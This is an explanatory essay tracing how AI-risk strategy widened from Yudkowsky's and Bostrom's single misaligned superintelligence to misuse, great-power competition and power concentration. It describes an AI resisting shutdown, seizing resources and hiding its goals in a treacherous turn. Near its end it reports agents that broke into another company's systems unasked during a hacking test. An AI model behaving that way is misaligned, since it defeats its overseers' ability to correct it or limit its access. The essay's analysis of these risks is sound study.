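# How AI strategy widened from one misaligned superintelligence to many kinds of AI risk

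## The lone misaligned superintelligence and what that picture assumed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. AI strategy is the study of what researchers, companies and governments should do about that risk and AI's other large effects. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, tell the history of the safety side of this work and define its subject as any AI risk whose moral weight is comparable to or greater than that of human extinction.

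Until about 2016, most writing on AI strategy focused on one scenario, in which a single AI system becomes far more capable than any human, turns out to have the wrong goals, and takes over the world. Writers have since added deliberate misuse of AI, dangers that arise from competition, a gradual loss of human influence, and small groups using AI to seize power. Most of these additions conflict with an assumption of the original scenario, so this section describes that scenario in some detail.

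The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk", which *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied to any event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. This includes a future in which humans live on indefinitely under a machine that gives them no say, but not a war that kills a billion people if civilisation recovers. Bostrom also gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning of an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and scientific creativity. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals.

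Two texts set out the scenario. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* as a chapter for a volume that Oxford University Press published in 2008. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which was largely his own creation and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, told much the same story at book length and in more careful terms.

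### The scenario, step by step

The picture begins with an AI that is good at designing AI. It can improve itself, the improved version is better at improving itself, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In Yudkowsky's version, as summarised by Haggstrom (2013), the process takes perhaps weeks or even hours to produce an AI that can take over the world.

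Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how AI could improve suddenly when AI research had been so slow. Physicists in Chicago piled up uranium and graphite layer by layer for weeks, and nothing dramatic happened until one more layer took the pile past the point where each fission caused, on average, at least one more. Similarly, if each self-improvement by an AI triggers an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the chain dies out after about 1,670 in all, but at 1.0006 it can continue indefinitely. Steady outside effort can therefore produce a sudden jump, so the pace of AI research is a poor guide to how fast the resulting AI will improve. The analogy shows that a jump is possible, but it gives no reason to think that AI has such a threshold at any particular place. For that, Yudkowsky relied on human evolution, in which a brain only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's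 took one species from caves to skyscrapers.

Bostrom wrote the same idea as an equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence I grows equals the optimisation power O applied to it (the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it) divided by its recalcitrance R (how hard it is to improve):

dI/dt = O / R

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort applied to improving it (O) divided by its resistance to improvement (R). At first human engineers supply O. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, and O rises in proportion to I. If R stays constant, I then grows exponentially. If R falls in proportion to 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and the model has I reaching infinity in a finite time. The speed of takeoff therefore depends mostly on R, which nobody had measured. Bostrom thought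 a takeoff of minutes to days, or of months to years, was more likely than one of decades, though he did not rule out the slow one.

A superintelligence would still have to turn its intelligence into power over physical things. Yudkowsky noted that neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second and that signals travel along nerve fibres at a half-millionth of the speed of light, so nothing in physics forbids a mind that runs a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would live through a year of thought every 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours, so it would have every reason to look for faster ways to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky's example was molecular nanotechnology: the AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories, gets someone to mix them, and has its own manufacturing base in about a week. He offered this as one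 imaginable route and said he did not know the best one.

An AI this far ahead of everybody else has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. It could use that lead to form a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. The term is neutral, and a democratic world government would also be a singleton. Scenarios that end with one dominant AI-enabled actor are called unipolar, and those that end with several comparable actors are called multipolar.

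The United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not use it to rule the world, an obvious counterexample to the idea that a decisive lead leads to takeover. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's reply that much of what restrains human governments need not restrain a machine. People will not usually stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI whose goal is to have more of something, with each extra unit worth as much as the last, has no such reason for caution.

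None of this is dangerous unless the AI's goals are wrong, and both men argued that point separately. Yudkowsky called skipping it the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow that the future will be full of them. His positive argument starts from the range of possible minds. All humans share one evolved design and occupy a tiny part of that range, so we can't predict a machine's behavior by imagining ourselves in its place, as we do with other people. On this view, an AI will be kind only if someone deliberately makes it so.

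Yudkowsky thought there were two ways to get that work wrong. Builders can choose the wrong goal, as a programmer would who wrote a favourite political system into an AI instead of the ends that system was meant to serve. Or they can fail to give the AI the goal they intended. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then take the result as their innate goal. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the network learned a category that also included microscopic pictures of smiley faces. In the laboratory, where the AI can only produce smiles by making people happy, it would appear to work. Once it had its own nanotechnology, it could satisfy the same goal by covering the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

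Bostrom turned the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that AIs with very different final goals have the same intermediate goals, including staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal therefore has a reason to stop humans from switching it off and to take matter and energy they need, including, as Yudkowsky pointed out, the atoms in their bodies.

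The last step is takeover, and Bostrom's account of it explains why testing might not help. Suppose a sponsor asks an AI to please him, and the AI finds that the surest way is to rewire his brain and turn him into a grinning idiot. If the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can stop it. If not, it may hide the plan and behave well until it does, then carry it out. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it means that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

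### Five premises

The strategic conclusions people drew from this story depend on five assumptions. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom listed them in this form, and both hedged some of them.

1. Capability arrives fast. AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it too quickly for institutions to respond, or for anyone to learn from smaller failures.
2. One system or project gets far ahead. Its lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, and the outcome is unipolar.
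3. Its goals are wrong by default. Unless somebody solves a hard technical problem beforehand, the system pursues ends that are incompatible with human survival or freedom.
4. Whoever solves alignment first thereby solves the main problem.
5. Other AI harms are small or recoverable by comparison.

The idea of a lone winner (premise 2) depends heavily on speed (premise 1). A one-year head start gives a project only a modest edge if takeoff lasts fifty years, but control of the world if takeoff lasts a week. Wrong goals (premise 3) would be a worry even in a slow takeoff with many AIs. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, reconstructs Bostrom's case for doom from three theses, which together cover premises 2 and 3: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and most goals lead to the same grab for resources.

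Premise 4 is the least obvious and perhaps the most consequential. It applies premise 2 to an aligned system. The same advantage that makes a misaligned first system fatal makes an aligned one sufficient, because it can stop later, worse systems from appearing. Yudkowsky also wrote that success on AI should help with nearly any other problem, so he wanted AI to come before nanotechnology and help handle it. The premise doesn't specify whose goals the aligned system serves.

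Premise 5 follows partly from scale. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) told readers of the *New Yorker* that Bostrom's book treats true AI as a danger that might exceed every earlier threat from technology. The premise also follows from an ethical rule. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom defends "maxipok", the rule that those who act for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the rule will give little weight to a harm from which the world recovers, however large it is. The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to this in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, arguing that Bostrom's definition is so strict that it puts events of mass suffering in a lesser class. Their objection concerns the values behind the premise, and a person could accept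 it and still think that takeover is the worst thing AI could do.

### What followed for strategy

Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, and usually decades of movement-building. A local strategy needs only one well-funded team. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome, the task is local, at least in theory, because someone has to get it right only once, in one place. But they have to do so on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

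He argued for planning around the sharp jump partly because he thought it probable and partly because he thought the two possible mistakes were unequal. A plan made for slow AI fails catastrophically if one system jumps ahead, while technical work done for the jump still helps if it never comes, since the plan can then shift to making most AIs friendly. This is a reasonable argument about hedging. Its weakness, which critics later pressed, is that effort and attention spent on one scenario are not available for the others.

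Yudkowsky doubted that governments could regulate supercomputers for long, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", and he expected the whole AI community to fight the attempt. He neither supported such rules nor planned to oppose them. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues considered a treaty to restrict AI development, judged it hard to enforce, and preferred to get a stably benevolent AI built first. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of talks between a grantmaker and MIRI's staff, describes the strategy as gathering people who can work out which theoretical problems must be solved to build a friendly AI, and finding the money to fund them. It lists outreach and strategy research among small pilot projects.

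Users hardly appear in this scenario. It has no long period in which millions of people and firms work with powerful AI, so it has little place for what they might do with it, or for the laws and habits that might develop around it. Governments appear mostly as a complication. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, starts from a simple calculation. If each AI project carries a risk p of catastrophe, humanity's chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, unless something ends the period of risk. With p at 5 per cent and fifty projects, the chance is below 8 per cent. Dewey wanted strategies that would still work if states nationalised, regulated or restricted the projects, and he expected many developers to be unable or unwilling to pay for safety.

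### What the early writers had already seen

Some early writers had considered other dangers. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included a repressive totalitarian world regime as well as a badly programmed superintelligence. Yudkowsky sketched a world with many AIs of roughly human ability, in which an "AI tribe" comes to dominate the economy, and therefore the future, without a war. He set this scenario aside because he did not believe that AI would advance all the way from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at the level of human genius.

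Bostrom went much further, and gave one of the fifteen chapters of *Superintelligence* to multipolar scenarios. He imagines that AI workers, or software copies of human brains, become cheap to duplicate. Wages then fall towards the cost of running one more copy, which is far below what a human needs to live. He compares us to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, once engines did their work for less. Humans who own capital might still live very well, since the economy would be enormous. His longer-run worry is that competition would reward the most productive minds, which might not enjoy anything or even be conscious. Bostrom calls the rich and busy civilisation this would leave a Disneyland without children. He also doubts that a balance of many powers would last, because a later technological leap or a treaty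 could still produce a singleton. The chapter therefore gives little reason to hope that many AIs will be safer than one. It had much less influence on what people worked on than the chapters about control.

The most thorough dissent came from the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, he and Yudkowsky argue over whether AIs will be able to improve themselves very quickly ("foom"). They wrote most of the exchange as blog posts in November and December 2008 and debated again in person in 2011. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence could transform the economy and even speed up growth enormously, but he disputed that this would happen in one place. Innovation, in his view, consists mostly of many small improvements spread across many firms, which leak, trade and copy them. He thought intelligence depends more on a large stock of accumulated knowledge than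 on a few deep insights, so a small team with a clever design would lag far behind the rest of the world in almost everything. Earlier jumps in growth, such as those from farming and industry, had not left one small group in control of the world.

Yudkowsky answered that the human brain had stayed the same through all of these precedents, whereas a mind that can rewrite itself would not. The disagreement is hard to settle from 2008 evidence, because Hanson reasons from a record of past innovation and Yudkowsky from a mechanism that the record does not contain. Others took sides according to which kind of reasoning they trusted. Writing on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would come gradually and without a dramatic first-mover advantage, though he found superintelligence itself less plausible than Hanson did. Yet when Yudkowsky later asked him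 which step of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) granted that AIs are "not automatically nice". At least for these economists, the dispute was mainly about premises 1 and 2.

Hanson also objected to the effect of the story on people who believe it. Anyone convinced that the first project takes everything has reason to treat every rival as a mortal enemy, and if enough people think this way, they could bring about the contest they fear. A commenter under Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* raised a concern about the winner. Yudkowsky hoped to build an AI that would act on the considered wishes of many people and not on his own. The commenter answered that Yudkowsky would still be choosing the procedure, however indirect it was, and that the AI would be carrying out "your love" for the world.

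## Arguments for widening the list of risks

Hanson and others had disputed the takeover scenario since 2008, but people added most of the new risks to the list after about 2016. They gave four main reasons. Some doubted that one AI system would leap far ahead of the rest. Some argued that even a perfectly obedient AI would not settle who commands it or how its owners compete. Some pointed to the harm that existing AI systems were already doing. Others wanted a larger field, with more researchers and institutions.

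A larger field may be well worth having, but wanting one is not evidence that any particular risk is real. Even if takeover were the only serious danger, the wish for a larger field would be just as good a reason to talk about misuse or war. The other arguments bear on which risks exist, although each proves less than it first seems to.

### Doubts about the classic case

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) gave a talk in London, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He began with the loosest argument for working on AI, that it will change the world enormously and so must be worth influencing. He objected that people who act early can't always steer a large change. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today could probably have done little about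 it. To have lasting influence, a person needs to find an outcome that is still undecided and will last once it is settled.

Garfinkel then criticised the takeover story. He found surprisingly little published work behind it: Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces, most of which predate the rise of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data). Few sceptics had answered it point by point, so nobody could say how well it would stand up to detailed criticism.

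Garfinkel also thought the story was hard to match to the way people build AI. In a standard example, the owner of a paperclip factory tells a superintelligent AI to "maximize paperclip production", and it turns the world's resources into paperclips. This requires a single system to become far more capable than everything else in a short time (premises 1 and 2), and he saw no clear reason to expect that. The AI in the example also becomes intelligent before it receives its goal, whereas in machine learning, developers give feedback from the start and the system becomes more capable through that feedback. Finally, the example assumes that human wishes are too subtle to write down (premise 3), but machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can write down how to do either.

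This last objection works well against the paperclip example but less well against Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, in which the network had learned from examples and behaved properly in the laboratory. A system can learn a subtle category and still misapply it in conditions unlike its training. It can also know what people want and pursue something else, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Garfinkel gave good reason to doubt that AI systems will have the wrong goals by default, but he did not show that they will have the right ones.

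In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel questioned one argument for instrumental convergence, which is that most possible goals would lead an AI to grab resources, so a real AI probably will. He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody should predict that airlines will fly that way. The prediction should depend on whether the process that produces a technology tends towards harmless designs. For AI, that means asking what training tends to produce, a question Garfinkel did not claim to have answered.

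Garfinkel also explained in the interview why gradual progress would matter. If AI learns to do more tasks each year, the first system that can do everything a person can do will arrive in a world full of other capable systems, many of them already better than people at particular jobs, so it would have no obvious route to sole control. Developers would also see small failures, such as mild deception, before large ones, and institutions would have some time to respond. Garfinkel did not think time alone would be enough, since people have long seen climate change coming and still haven't dealt with it adequately.

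*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) pointed out that the sudden jump in *Superintelligence* supports the decisive strategic advantage, the treacherous turn, and the claim that developers can't learn by trial and error. Among people who gave up the sudden jump, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still feared misaligned AI, but expected human values to fade gradually as AI spread through the economy. Others turned to misuse, great-power war and competition that erodes human values, none of which requires misalignment. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and thought that the dangers unrelated to alignment would rarely be existential in scale. Rejecting premises 1 and 2 is therefore a reason to worry less about a lone takeover, but worrying more about other risks requires separate evidence.

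Garfinkel felt the same discomfort. He had more sympathy for some of the newer arguments, but many consisted of only a couple of blog posts, and he would not have advocated spending millions of dollars based on them. In the 2018 talk he had warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He considered this a warning sign, like a car's check-engine light. Asked whether he had seen it happen, he gave himself as an example. He had come to AI through worries about accidents and now put relatively more weight on war and instability.

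Drift in arguments can be a sign of motivated reasoning or of people correcting their mistakes. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel credited a 2018 post by Christiano against fast takeoff with changing many minds, and said he saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. Hanson had made a similar case in 2008. So at least part of the change came from a better statement of an old objection, rather than from anything new people had learned about AI.

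### What an obedient AI would leave unsolved

Even if every AI did exactly what its operator wanted, operators would still want different things, some would want to dominate everyone else, and many would be competing. If their orders or their competition could do damage as lasting as an AI takeover, whoever solved alignment first would have solved only part of the main problem, contrary to premise 4.

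Allan Dafoe, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a research programme on this idea. His *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) listed four sources of catastrophic risk: totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman AI that lacks human values, and competition that forces everybody to give up what they care about to keep up. Only the third requires a misaligned system. Dafoe thanked Daniel Dewey, who by then ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, for stating these risks clearly. Dewey's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) had already separated misalignment risks from strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors respond to AI.

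Dafoe thought institutions mattered for misalignment too, because safety work takes time and a lab or country in a race may skip it. He cited *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model of such races by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Although his document consists mainly of open questions, he made the strong claim that good institutions are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for handling all four risks, and that without them safety might require a technical miracle. This is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's local strategy, in which one good team could succeed without the rest of the world.

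In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe (2020) accepted that superintelligence is sufficient for existential risk from AI but denied that it is necessary. The world might instead contain an ecology of many AI agents and services, or AI might be a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that changes the economy and warfare in mundane ways. Better sensors and cyberweapons, for example, could increase the risk of nuclear war without anything resembling a superintelligence. This argument establishes that other routes to catastrophe exist but not how likely they are, and Dafoe recommended a broad portfolio of work largely because of that uncertainty. He wrote that the more a person believes in the lone superintelligence, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups that might build it.

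In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) tried to analyze existential risk from AI without relying on the concept of superintelligence. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. They call a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive it, which is a stricter test than the usual one of whether a system has unintended goals.

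"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" suggests that any of several abilities might make a system prepotent: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself too fast for anyone to intervene, or manipulating nations into handing over their resources. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it, because it only has to get past the immune system.

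Critch and Krueger's "human fragility argument" is that people need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, so most large changes to the planet would kill us. A prepotent system that nobody has tried to make safe would therefore probably be fatal, just as a randomly generated planet would be. This is another counting argument, and Garfinkel's aeroplane-window objection applies to it, since developers don't pick their systems at random. Critch and Krueger partly allow for this. They say that coordinated effort would reduce the danger, but that nobody has a theory good enough to predict how much effort would be needed.

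Their objection to premise 4 is about how many people and systems are involved. They use "single/single delegation" for one person or unified institution directing one AI system, and "multi/multi delegation" for many stakeholders directing many systems. Most technical safety research had studied the single/single case. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that this arrangement would not last long. Outsiders would want a share in controlling any powerful system, and its creators might disagree over how to use it. The creators would also have a financial incentive to sell copies, and rival laboratories would try to reproduce the system.

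Whether people could then coordinate without special technical tools is an open question. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent, since it banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite a discouraging one, the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from competing firms interacted badly. They do not predict which precedent AI will follow, and they justify early work on multi/multi delegation, in which many people delegate to many AI systems, as a value judgement about being prepared.

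The multiplicity thesis assumes a takeoff slow enough for rivals to copy the leading system before its owner can stop them. The worry about competition therefore depends on Garfinkel being at least partly right to doubt premises 1 and 2. The worry about command applies even if he is wrong, because, as Dafoe pointed out, the developer of an aligned superintelligence would still have to settle who controls it and who shares its benefits. Dafoe called this problem constitution design, and it is most acute when there is only one winner.

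Critch and Krueger also gave researchers a new way to sort catastrophes. They first ask whether a single team was responsible. If so, they ask whether the team knew the system would become unstoppable, whether it knew the system was misaligned, and whether it released the system on purpose. The answers separate five kinds of failure. In one, nobody builds a dangerous system, but one group's deployed product learns a missing ability from another group's open-source algorithm. In another, a team knowingly deploys a lethal system. They identify social conditions that make these failures more likely, such as unsafe races and the enfeeblement of people who depend on machines. They say their goal was not to show that any of this was likely.

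### Harm from systems that already exist

Premise 5 treats other AI harms as small or recoverable. In 2020, Dafoe listed AI systems already used for surveillance, for shaping online discussion under authoritarian governments, and for decisions about jobs, loans and criminal sentences. None of these systems was superintelligent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explicitly argues for widening the discussion on this ground. Many scenarios of misaligned AI assume a system of at least human level. The paper accepts that some of these risks deserve attention, but argues that discussion of existential risk should also cover less powerful systems, including those of 2022.

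Present harms from AI matter whether or not they could ever end civilisation. The claim that they also make an existential catastrophe more likely is separate, and it needs a mechanism that connects, say, a biased loan decision or a polarised electorate to extinction or permanent collapse. Evidence of the harms is not enough to establish that mechanism.

Critch and Krueger wrote in June 2020 that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, but that some of their problems might grow with the technology. Solutions to the safety problems of self-driving cars might carry over to more powerful systems. If they did not, people might trust the solutions anyway, which would be worse. Fairness and accountability could also become matters of survival if AI gained far more influence over the world.

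The observed harms probably did more to change which risks researchers regarded as normal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, described accident risks in terms that, in Garfinkel's view, AI researchers found more recognisable than the older thought experiments. Many researchers still worry more about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Computer science researchers were among the first to warn about AI, many of them over existential threats, but the survey team writes that it found "a very different story" in the answers. An open question like this measures what comes to mind first, so a researcher who thinks extinction quite possible could still name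 a more immediate concern.

### The case for a broader field

One argument for widening the list is that a field covering many risks can recruit security scholars, economists and mainstream computer scientists, and that the world will be better prepared with more people working on those risks. None of the main authors put it quite so simply, and their versions differ.

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assessed AI risk as a cause for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because people would try to prevent it, but that the stakes made the risk important.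 He also thought misuse by authoritarians or terrorists could do nearly limitless damage. He gave unemployment and inequality lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected.

Most of these reasons concern how large and how likely a risk is, while neglectedness concerns where extra money would do the most good. Field-building falls under tractability. Karnofsky saw little overlap between the organisations working on AI risk and mainstream AI research, and he thought philanthropy was well placed to support the slow growth of a field, even if the early research turned out not to matter. He suggested that policy institutions might start with nearer-term questions, such as surveillance and drones. He did not offer any of this as evidence that a risk was real. He also saw a downside to publicity, which had already contributed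 to crude media coverage and might bring premature regulation.

Dafoe put more weight on field-building. In the 2020 essay he estimated that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from benefits other than its answers, such as expertise, credibility and networks of people. He wanted the field to be a "metropolis" connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, not an isolated island. One reason was uncertainty. When governments tried to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, personalities and technical details that nobody could have planned for decades earlier. A field that expects similar surprises needs many kinds of expert.

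Researchers may also shorten the list of risks to make agreement easier. Critch and Krueger focused on human extinction and set aside other global catastrophes, partly because extinction is concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, asked why people who give great weight to the distant future had turned towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. Part of her answer was that alignment looked more promising than some had expected, AI was advancing at a pace that gave ambitious people time to try to control it, and American governance was, she thought, in a worse state than people might have expected. Another reason she gave was that many people find a power grab more plausible than extinction. Concern about it therefore unites more people, which creates an incentive, perhaps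 an unconscious one, to emphasise it. She leaned towards giving non-extinction risks more priority than she had before, but worried that she was partly deferring to the mood around her.

### How opinion is spread across the risks

Early surveys focused on whether AI might end in disaster rather than how. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Respondents in the more speculative fields gave about a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, and those in ordinary technical research gave about 7 per cent. People who thought the question silly may not have replied.

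For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 (56 per cent) replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of five ways, or in some other way.

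In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two other scenarios came from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. In one, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. In the other, many AIs accidentally learn to seek influence and eventually take all of it from humans. The survey also included war made worse by AI, citing Dafoe's 2018 agenda, and deliberate misuse, citing Karnofsky.

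The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other scenarios", but individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. For Superintelligence, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

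The median respondent still gave a total probability of 50 per cent to the three scenarios that involve misaligned AI. But 69 per cent said that they had lowered their estimate for Superintelligence since their first year in the field. Because the estimates all assume that a catastrophe has happened, a respondent could have lowered this one just because they came to think that something else would happen first. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. The respondents also already worked on the subject, so the survey can show how they divided their worry but not whether it was justified.

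No one has repeated this survey, and the nearest recent evidence is much weaker. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, publicly answered a poll. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas and had given them memos arguing for those ideas beforehand.

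The philosopher William MacAskill ran a separate poll there, which he reported in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He asked attendees where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. The 16 who replied ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Respondents could also have ranked power concentration first while thinking it the less likely danger, because the question was about where one more person would help most. MacAskill thought that AI safety still received 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on power concentration.

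Experts outside these circles disagree about more basic matters. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about why they disagree, and noted that even they are often sceptical of work on catastrophic risk.

| Year | Work | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk | Argues that a self-improving AI with the wrong goals could take over |
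| 2008 | The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate | Hanson disputes that one project would pull far ahead |
| 2013 | *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Models a race to develop AI |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Gives the takeover scenario its fullest statement |
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Makes misuse and accidents a philanthropic priority |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and others | Restates accident risks for machine learning researchers |
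| 2017 | Dewey | Separates strategic risks from misalignment |
| 2018 | Dafoe | Lists four sources of catastrophe, three of which don't need misalignment |
| 2018 | Garfinkel | Questions the sudden jump and the older thought experiments |
| 2019 | Adamczewski | Traces how the arguments for prioritising AI had changed |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger | Replace superintelligence with prepotence and study many people directing many systems |
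| 2020 | Dafoe, second paper | Calls superintelligence sufficient but not necessary for existential risk |
| 2021 | Clarke and colleagues | Find specialists divided over which scenario is most likely |
| 2022 | *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* | Brings less powerful systems into the discussion |
| 2023 | Burden et al. | Write a history of AI existential safety |
| 2025 | Field | Surveys AI experts on why they disagree |
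| 2026 | Hutchinson | Asks why attention has moved away from extinction |

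## Misuse by people

Misuse is the simplest addition to the list. Somebody uses AI to do harm, so the AI's own goals need not be wrong. It is harder to say whether misuse could cause an existential catastrophe, as opposed to a lot of crime and some very bad attacks.

Karnofsky had named misuse as a concern in 2016, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) tried to analyse it as a whole. Its 26 authors included Dafoe, Garfinkel and Dario Amodei. The paper considered only AI that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and grouped threats by what an attacker would damage: digital, physical or political security. Its imagined attacks include a ransomware epidemic and a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister, neither of which threatens human survival. The conclusion, though, looked ahead to powerful systems with a "just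 add your own goals" property, which whoever controlled them could use to do damage on an unprecedented scale.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Brundage and colleagues count only uses intended to undermine somebody's security, and they judge harm from the victim's point of view. They leave out indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and races in which competitors cut corners on safety without meaning harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses nearly the same definition and explicitly excludes accidents and incompetence.

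Negligence is therefore not misuse. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system without testing it may cause patients to die, but nobody intends their deaths. A developer who releases a model knowing that terrorists will probably use it is a harder case. Only the terrorists misuse the model, although the developer may deserve much of the blame.

States write their own laws and can do great harm without breaking them, so legality can't settle what counts as misuse. Anderljung and Hazell count the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang as misuse. Brundage and colleagues' appeal to the victim's point of view rightly covers this case, but it may also cover too much, since a court that sends a murderer to prison harms him on purpose. Identifying misuse therefore requires judging which intended harms are wrong. Anderljung and Hazell accept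 that this makes misuse a contentious and political concept, and they keep to cases that most people would recognise as harmful.

A criminal might send an AI agent to extort money from one company, only for the agent to go on to attack hospitals he never meant to touch. The extortion would be misuse, while the attack on the hospitals would be misalignment if the agent was pursuing something he did not intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the company's model GPT-6 Astra, describes separate plans for malicious people using the model and for the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test of their hacking ability, which was not misuse because nobody had asked them to do it.

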